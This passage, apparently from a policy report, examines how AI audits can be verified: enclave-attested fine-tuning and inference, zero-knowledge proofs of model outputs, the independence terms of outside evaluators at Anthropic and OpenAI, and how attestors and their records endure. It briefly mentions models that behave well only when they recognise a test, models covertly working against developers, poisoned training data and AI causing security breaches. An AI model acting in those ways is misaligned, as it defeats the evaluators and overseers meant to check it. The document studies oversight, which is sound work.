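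The customer has to choose the blocks after receiving the hashes, because a company that knew the sample in advance could cheat on the other blocks. If the customer checks a random fraction *π* of the blocks and the company has tampered with *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − *π*)^*k*. Large frauds are therefore easy to catch. For Llama-3.1-8B, checking 5 per cent of the blocks gave a 99.3 per cent chance of detecting a company that had skipped half the training steps. But a company that altered a tenth of the parameters at a single step might touch only one block, and checking half of all the blocks would then give only a 50 per cent chance of catching it.

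A customer who knows where to look is also more likely to catch tampering. If the company had poisoned a tenth of the training examples, checking a random 20 per cent of all blocks would catch it 35.9 per cent of the time. Checking 10 per cent of just the blocks where data enters the model would catch it 97.8 per cent of the time.

AFTUNE slowed the fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, by 11 to 28 per cent, and that of Llama-3.1-8B by 18 to 36 per cent. Larger blocks reduced the slowdown. For every 2,048 training examples, the Qwen model also needed 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage.

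AFTUNE can check a model's replies in the same way, but different machines round numbers slightly differently, so the enclave has to tolerate small mismatches. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a compact 16-bit number format, this tolerance allowed deliberate tampering with the calculation. They recommend using at least 32-bit numbers to check replies.

The customer in this design supplied the data and settings, so it can recognise a departure from them. When a developer makes promises about its own training, no outsider is in that position. A system like AFTUNE could have backed up Anthropic's answer to METR about chain-of-thought pressure only if METR had first seen the full training recipe.

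### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in the chip maker. It lets the owner of secret weights prove that they produce a particular reply to a particular prompt, without revealing anything else about them. The owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, which identifies them much as a hash does, then expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and proves that they all hold.

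Checking such a proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation, because the checker can test the result with random numbers. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose somebody claims that matrix *A* times matrix *B* equals *C*, where each has 4,000 rows and columns. Redoing the multiplication in the obvious way takes 64 billion small multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random list of 4,000 numbers, *r*, multiply *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, and see whether this equals *C* times *r*. That takes 48 million small multiplications, and if even one entry in *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this test that also work when the checker cannot see the matrices.

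Producing the proof is the slow part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier system, at 388 seconds for one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. Two much faster systems came out in November 2026. One is FlashProve, released by Anthropic and collaborators at three other institutions; Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main figures. The other is Solberg's *Sable* (2026).

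| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model proved | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
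| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two systems ran on different GPUs and measured ordinary inference differently, so the overheads are only roughly comparable. Maverick is the largest model for which any of these sources reports a proof, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token, about 16 billion parameters by Solberg's count. Sable's smaller model uses all of its parameters for each token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic says that an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick. At FlashProve's average speed, the same task takes about nine seconds.

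These speeds make small evaluations feasible. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's top choice after a given text, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. Proving 500 such answers, each with a full 1,024 tokens of text, would take one GPU about 78 minutes. The proofs would fill 9.4 gigabytes and take nearly two and a half hours to check one after another. A reader would also need the questions and answers to check the proofs, so the developer could train its next model on those questions. The enclave design prevents this.

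The greater difficulty is that the proofs cover a slightly different model. GPUs normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can change the result, but a proof needs exact whole numbers. Both systems therefore prove a whole-number version of the model. Solberg found that the top choice of Sable's version matched the original's at only 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text collection. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's version in full. A company that wanted to prove its replies exactly would have to serve the whole-number version to customers. That might be acceptable, since Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU.

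Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries in the preprint *FlashProve-Next* to prove that a reply came from a particular model, even when the model runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and picks words at random. The model tested has only 0.6 billion parameters, the proof took 450 seconds, and part of the argument that the proof hides the model's weights is unfinished.

Readers also depend on the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve's team used Lean, a program for verifying mathematical arguments, to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements. But Help Net Security reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

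FlashProve's release also fulfilled Anthropic's public commitment, noted earlier in *AViD Workshop 2026*, to develop a "prototype of provable inference". Anyone can download the code and confirm without an auditor that the prototype exists. Anthropic did not promise to use it, and Ticong reports no announced integration into the company's commercial Claude services.

### Is today's model the one the auditor tested?

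Suppose an auditor tested a model in January, and in June a customer wants to know whether a reply came from the same model. Schnabl and colleagues designed a procedure for this:

1. In January, the test enclave publishes its signed report in the log. The report contains the hash of the weights, which we can call *H*, the hash of the test and the score.
2. In June, the company starts a new enclave to serve customers. The enclave fetches the January report, hashes the weights that the company loads, and stops if the result is not *H*.
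3. The customer checks the new enclave's measurement and signature before sending a prompt. The reply comes back with a signed report that links the weights, the prompt, the reply and the January score.
4. The customer checks that both reports contain *H*. If the company fine-tuned the model in March, the hash will be different.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the customer would instead compare the commitment to the weights, and the company would not need to serve the model from an enclave. Some links still depend on trust with either method.

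| Link | Evidence | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The January score came from weights *H* | The test enclave's signed report | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the enclave's software |
| Nobody has changed the January report | The log and its witnesses | That few of the witnesses are corrupt |
| The June reply came from weights *H* | The serving enclave's report, or a proof | The chip maker, or the proof software |
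| The test was a good one | None | Whoever chose the test |

The third link is often missing, because customers of the big cloud services can't get such a report. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of tools for governing AI in use, found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers enclave-protected inference through its API. Anthropic has also worked on enclaves, but the stated purpose of its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* is to protect its weights and its users' data.

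The hash comparison also fails if the company serves a different version of the model than the auditor tested. A company might submit a 4-bit copy for testing because the full model does not fit in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave make the copy and sign a report linking the two hashes. The report proves where the copy came from, but the customer has to trust that both versions behave alike. In the prototype, their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points.

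A matching hash covers only the weights. A company could still add hidden instructions to the customer's prompt before it reaches the enclave, or filter the reply afterwards, unless the customer's own software sends the prompt and checks the report.

### Chip makers and test setters

With an attested test, the auditor can no longer invent a score and the company can't quietly substitute an easier model, but readers have to rely on a handful of chip makers. Amazon designed the enclaves in the prototype, vouches for them, rents out the computers that contain them, and sells access to AI models through Bedrock. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose whom to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it makes the weights and questions less safe, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Researchers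 have found security flaws in several makers' enclaves, and enclaves also tend to offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a reader check a result without trusting the chip maker, but neither they nor enclaves show whether the test was worth running. An enclave would sign the result of 500 trivial questions just as it would sign that of a demanding test. Secret questions make this worse, because the public cannot read and judge them. In the *Attestable Audits* design, the auditor agrees the test with a regulator. Where no regulator takes part, a university panel could read the questions in confidence and sign a statement about what they cover, which the log could hold next to the score. The panel would still have to allow for models that behave well only when they recognise a test.

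## Neutrality: who pays, who selects and who may publish

Enclaves and cryptographic proofs can show that a test score is genuine, but people still decide which tests to run, whom to interview and what the public may read. If the audited company makes those decisions, even a scrupulous auditor can leave readers with the wrong impression. Readers can't inspect an auditor's motives directly, but they can ask about seven practical arrangements, most of which leave a written record.

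| Part of neutrality | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Does the company pay, and could the amount depend on the findings? | The contract, the auditor's accounts |
| Other business | Does the auditor or its parent earn money from the company in some other way? | Partnership announcements, annual reports |
| Choice of staff | Can the company reject individual auditors, and on what grounds? | The contract |
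| Choice of scope | Who picked the models, the dates and the questions? | The scope statement in the report |
| Redaction | What may the company remove, and for how long? | The contract, the auditor's comments on the cuts |
| Publication | Can the company stop or delay the report? | The contract |
| Retaliation | What could the company do to the auditor after a hostile finding? | The contract, past cases |

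Who pays an auditor, who selects what it sees and who may publish are separate questions. An unpaid auditor may see only what the company selects, and a well-paid one may have an unrestricted right to publish.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised that the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. The phrase is vague, since an employee in marketing has much less access than one who trains models.

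Negotiations over the details followed. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

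Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is so far its only member. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

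OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how they will divide the work. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and will separately assess the company's monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a lab that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

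The announcements and the press coverage give the following terms. "Unclear" marks a term that they leave open.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 11 weeks for its first published assessment under these terms | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended in early 2027 | Unclear |
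| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Payment | None, but free use of Claude | Unclear | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Unclear |
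| Company approves evaluator's staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Interviews with employees | Employees may talk as they would to a colleague | With a pre-approved list | Unclear | With pre-approved researchers | Unclear |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
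| Publication | No company veto | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | Unclear | Editorial control, but nothing about internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
| Escalation of disputes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | To executives, then a board committee, or to the committee directly | Unclear |

More time does not necessarily bring more access. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. If Apollo's team of six works full time for four months, it will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI. But METR could talk to Anthropic's employees much more freely than Apollo can to OpenAI's.

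Transluce warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. This is strong evidence that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, because Transluce negotiated the terms and has no obvious reason to understate its access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the programme as a whole also falls short, though he welcomes it and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

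OpenAI presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that the company's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord calls for independent assessments of a company's controls and does not mention employee-like access. OpenAI could therefore keep the promise of 29 September and still break the one of 12 September, so a tracker should list them separately.

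### Why the companies hold back

The companies' main reason is secrecy. Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. It offers evaluators deep access so that they can see this material and give the public reasoned conclusions about it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share the architecture, after an internal review, when an assessment needs it.

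The fear of leaks is reasonable. On 31 August 2026, METR disclosed two notable security incidents from that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. A key to an unreleased model would have been much more valuable. METR's precautions include six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed" (METR, 2026). METR's team embedded at Anthropic keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

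OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila gave reporters another reason, saying that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. This would justify starting with a small pilot, but it is a weaker reason for restricting conversations with staff, because the company already knew that evaluators wanted them. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

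The harshest criticism is in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine, whose parent organisation discloses that it has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI decides much of what the evaluators may investigate and sets different terms for each. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

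A company has good reason to screen outside evaluators for security risks, and Transluce's agreement limits screening to security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Different terms for each evaluator may also make sense, since their tasks differ. Control over scope is a more serious problem, because an evaluator can do excellent work on a question that the company chose for its safe answer. OpenAI lets METR set its own priorities, but only within the selected training run and the agreed access, so it matters why OpenAI picked that run. The choice looks defensible, because the largest run is a natural place to look for trouble.

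Transluce handles scope better than most evaluators. It can ask for more access as it goes, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Other evaluators can then point to any refusal in their own negotiations.

### Conversations with employees

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees point out what evaluators are missing.

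Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI first. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to talk to others and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. But an engineer who wants to report a problem that a manager has hidden would still have to let the company know about the conversation, which gives the employees with the most to report the strongest reason not to come forward.

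Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a team switched off a safety monitor for a week in May. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and report what it finds. If it cannot see those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

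The rule has some merit because engineers can misremember events, and a formal statement gives readers an identifiable body to blame if the claim is false. But OpenAI can leave a true but embarrassing story unconfirmed, and readers may learn only that it declined to confirm something. Apollo could reduce this weakness by publishing how many statements it requested, the subject of each and how long OpenAI took to answer.

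Employees may also worry about their jobs. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's latest dismissals show the dangers of self-regulation. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so this is an advocate's view. Employers also dismiss people for ordinary reasons, including breaches of confidentiality unrelated to safety. Deciding between these explanations would take personnel records, messages and interviews with the people who left.

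An embedded evaluator could examine that evidence, but OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, not on how the company treats employees who raise concerns. Until somebody examines it, staff have to guess how risky it is to talk. If they believed OpenAI punishes people for talking, evaluators would lose information even if the belief were wrong. An agreement could address this by barring the company from asking which employees had spoken to an evaluator, and by letting the evaluator interview people after they leave.

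### Redaction and the right to publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents or practices. According to the terms quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

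The first big test came on 5 November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

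The finding was awkward for Anthropic. The public version of an August report described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, compares this with the private version that METR had read, which gave a central estimate of a factor just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

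Anthropic's public statement was literally true but left out this uncertainty. METR was able to publish the comparison, which is evidence that the ban on vetoes had some practical effect.

Because of the redactions, readers can still only accept or reject METR's judgement, as they cannot redo the most important parts of the analysis. METR could at least publish a hash of the full report, so that readers could check the hidden passages against it if Anthropic ever allowed their release.

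OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is more restrictive. OpenAI receives the report before release and can ask for redactions of any non-public information, which could cover almost everything Transluce learns on site. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about internal-only models, even though it will have access to at least one. The ban matters because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it to customers.

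The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, including those on unreleased models. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a finding, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so informing it does not replace informing the public.

Companies may also ask for time to fix problems before findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles include such a delay. Security researchers commonly give software makers a similar delay, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay needs a fixed end date, since a company that could extend it indefinitely could in effect block publication. A finding that a manager skipped a test does not help attackers, so it should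 not need the same delay.

### The Forum's five conditions and AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with outside evaluation of AI, published an open letter on 18 September that more than 100 people have signed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. No AI developer owns or governs them, they have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and no payment depends on their findings. They disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.
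2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the board without filtering, and publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only certain critical interests, such as security and customers' privacy.
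4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators have reasonable protection from lawsuits, and funding that they can count on after such a finding.
5. Evaluators have the access of the company's own highly privileged employees for the purposes of the evaluation, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The exceptions protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

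Signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and employees of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. Evaluators gain from some of these conditions, particularly wide access and secure funding, but the first would also bar them from profitable work. On the announced terms, neither company satisfies all five conditions.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
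|---|---|---|
| Independence | Largely met on money | Varies. Transluce takes no payment, while Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| Several evaluators | Partly met. Only METR has the highest access | Partly met. All four initially work on alignment and safeguards |
| Transparency | Partly met. No veto, but heavy redaction of evidence | Partly met. Transluce has a direct route to a board committee but cannot publish on internal-only models |
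| No retaliation | No specific protection announced | No specific protection announced |
| Employee-like access | Nearly met, except for model architecture | Not met, by Transluce's own description |

Anthropic comes much closer on access, but the Forum's exceptions cover third parties' data, not the company's own designs. OpenAI leads in the number of organisations with embedded staff, and Anthropic's announced terms do not clearly match Transluce's right to approach the board committee.

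Infobae lists Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators as expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. They include no equivalent of the Forum's condition on retaliation. Anthropic's lowest tier also conflicts with the requirement of freedom to publish, since SecureBio needs permission to do so. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

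Protection from retaliation is the easiest condition to overlook because it matters only after a bad finding. Even without suing or refusing to pay, a company may be able to punish an evaluator by ending its access or choosing another one next time. An evaluator that hopes for a second invitation may soften its first report without being asked. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may still be negotiating those terms while it writes its pilot report. A company could weaken the incentive to soften reports by committing at the start to several assessments, whatever the first one finds.

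The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard that defines a set of terms for outside evaluations. The letter lists METR, SecureBio and Transluce among the standard's early adopters. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report on OpenAI to document the conditions it worked under. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare agreements without piecing them together from blog posts and leaks, and companies would find it harder to describe narrow access in flattering words. A mention of AEF-1 in a report does not guarantee independence, because an evaluator can use the standard to report poor terms as well as good ones.

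### Accenture, Goodfire and other business

Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models, try to break them and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude.

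Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on which test is applied. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion. Even if Anthropic's entire billion went to Accenture, which nothing in the announcement indicates, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of that revenue. By this measure, Accenture would be less dependent on Anthropic than a small nonprofit with only a few donors is on them.

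Accenture does badly on the Forum's first condition, which concerns whether the evaluator has other significant commercial business with the company. A consultancy that advises clients to use Claude would suffer if its own evaluators declared Claude unsafe. Faculty's staff might also feel more pressure than one would expect from the figure for the whole firm, because $200 million a year could be a large part of one unit's budget.

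Unlike many nonprofits, Accenture is large enough to recruit engineers quickly, survive the loss of a client and absorb the cost of a lawsuit. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI. Anthropic could therefore reasonably use Faculty for technical tests that another team can repeat, and have somebody else judge whether it kept its promises. Accenture could also publish its income from Claude-related work each year and keep the evaluators' pay separate from it.

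Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the lab Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, although a company that has attracted one offer may attract another. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI resembles contract work, and OpenAI's description of its own researchers as the primary audience supports him. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but its main purpose is to help OpenAI debug training, so counting it as an outside attestation would be misleading.

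### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Some critics say that METR is not independent of Anthropic even though the company does not pay it. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, and later helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. AI safety is also a small field in which evaluators and developers share friends, conferences and former employers.

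METR discloses that it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. This answers the charge that Anthropic bought the verdict, but assessors can be lenient with friends without being paid. The old grant is also weak evidence of bias, because it came from a funder other than Anthropic and predates METR's existence as a separate organisation.

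METR's published record is more useful. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's November report contradicted the impression Anthropic had given in August. An evaluator that wanted only to please the company would probably have written neither. But METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from a particular model was low, and it withdrew some objections because of answers that the public cannot read. Those judgements may be right, but a sympathetic reviewer could get them wrong without noticing.

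Besides financial ties, evaluators could disclose recent employment at the company, close personal relationships with its staff and any job offers, and withdraw from work where these are serious. OpenAI's protocols for its four evaluators cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But in a field this small, excluding everyone with a connection would rule out many of the people competent to do the work. A second team with different ties could re-examine a sample of METR's conclusions from the same private evidence, and the friendships would matter much less if it reached the same results.

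### Changing who picks the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

Reuters notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. The best evidence on how this can affect auditors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

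Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client, and researchers found that many invented readings just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

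For two years, the researchers and the regulator ran a different system for a randomly selected group of factories and left the others under the old rules. They made the following changes:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which they called back-checks.
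4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories also reduced their pollution. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed or whether any one would have worked alone.

Central payment would be the easiest feature for a pool of AI evaluators to copy without state backing. Developers would pay a fixed annual sum to an independent fund, which would hire the evaluators and set their fees. Developers would still supply the money, but could not use it to reward a friendly evaluator or punish a hostile one. Anthropic has acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and such a fund would be one candidate. This leaves open how much money the fund would need and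 what would happen if developers stopped paying.

Random assignment is harder because few organisations have the necessary skills, and companies will insist on vetting anyone who sees their secrets. A compromise would be a common list of evaluators that have all passed the same security checks. Each developer could strike off one name, and the fund would draw at random from the rest. With five names on the list, a company that wanted a particular lenient evaluator would have a one-in-four chance of getting it, rather than the certainty it has when it chooses for itself. The draw would also have to exclude evaluators with a conflict of interest, such as Accenture for Anthropic.

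Back-checks suit some kinds of AI audit well. A second team can rerun a capability test, reread a sample of transcripts or confirm the date of a test record. If an auditor misstates ten of fifty findings, a second team that rechecks five at random has about a 69 per cent chance of catching at least one of the errors. An auditor who knows this in advance has good reason to be careful. But the second team needs the same evidence, so the company would have to agree before the first audit begins to preserve it and allow the return visit.

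Gujarat's auditors measured quantities that others could remeasure, and compared them with a legal limit. AI evaluators often have to judge whether a safeguard is adequate, and two honest teams may disagree. A bonus for matching the second team would then reward conformity. Bonuses would make sense only for simple facts, such as whether a test took place before release.

The regulator also had enforcement powers that a voluntary pool would lack. Factories could not escape oversight by withdrawing from the audit scheme, and they had reason to reduce their pollution because the regulator could act on an honest report. An AI developer that disliked its randomly assigned evaluator could leave the pool. A contract could discourage this, for example by requiring a year's notice, payment of the remaining fees and a public statement of the reasons, but the company would first have to agree to it.

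## Stability: how attestors end and how records outlive them

A contract can make a developer give a year's notice before it leaves a pool of evaluators, but it cannot keep the pool operating. Anyone who wants to check the White House Accord in 2040 will depend on bodies that may have closed by then. The organisation, its signing keys and its records all need to last, and any of them can survive without the others.

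### Organisation, keys and records

Suppose the tracker whose log holds the Accord runs out of money in 2031. Before closing, it gives two libraries the logged files, the last checkpoint with the witnesses' cosignatures, and the public keys for checking those signatures. In 2040 an insurer can get all of this from either library, rebuild the hash tree and compare its root with the one in the checkpoint. Nobody can add new records, but the old ones are as easy to check as before. If the libraries had kept only the files, the insurer would have nothing to compare them with.

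An organisation can also lose its key, in a fire for example, and carry on working. It can publish a new key, but readers need a reason to believe the new key belongs to it. The best evidence is a statement signed with the old key, which the organisation must prepare before the loss.

A tracker's private key can be misused after the tracker closes. If a departing founder sells a laptop that still holds the key, the buyer can sign a false attestation and date it 2030. The signature would be valid, and readers could expose the forgery only by finding that the last cosigned checkpoint does not cover it. A tracker that is closing should destroy its private key in front of outsiders and distribute copies of its public key as widely as possible.

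Records are the easiest of the three to preserve because someone else can hold them. The canton of Geneva, for example, holds deeds signed by armed groups that have since dissolved.

### Money

METR carried out most of the outside reviews described so far, so its finances matter to anyone who relies on those reviews. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile in a database of grant seekers, gives METR's revenue as $13.6 million and its operating budget as $8.2 million. An AI-written summary in the profile dates both figures to 2025, so the year may be wrong. According to METR's *Updates*, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

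At the old budget, $71 million would last between eight and nine years. But METR plans to do much more with the money, including investigating incidents and evaluating monitoring systems. At four times the old budget, the money would last little more than two years. Funding commitments are also promises of future payment, which a donor in difficulty might not keep.

METR's funding comes from many sources. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) describes a grant of about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, with about $17 million going to METR. METR also lists individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, and several pooled funds. According to Impala's profile, no source provided half or more of METR's revenue, so METR could probably survive the loss of any one donor.

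METR also receives public money from the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. This funding gives METR weak state backing but no power over any company.

Stricter neutrality can make an attestor less stable. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI laboratories, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that a frontier company's employee makes or directs. The new rule removes a conflict of interest but excludes many people who understand METR's work and could afford to support it.

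Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, depends more heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $8.5 million from the same funder in April 2025. Grants of that size make closure unlikely for some years, but a change in Coefficient Giving's priorities could do Epoch AI great damage.

Salaries are the main cost of auditing, while storing a few thousand documents costs very little. An attestor could therefore set aside a small fund that its managers may spend only on preserving its records, so that the records survive even if a funding crisis stops new audits.

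### Acquisition

An attestor can also stop being an outside body when a company it assesses buys it, even if its staff, offices and records stay in place. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches.

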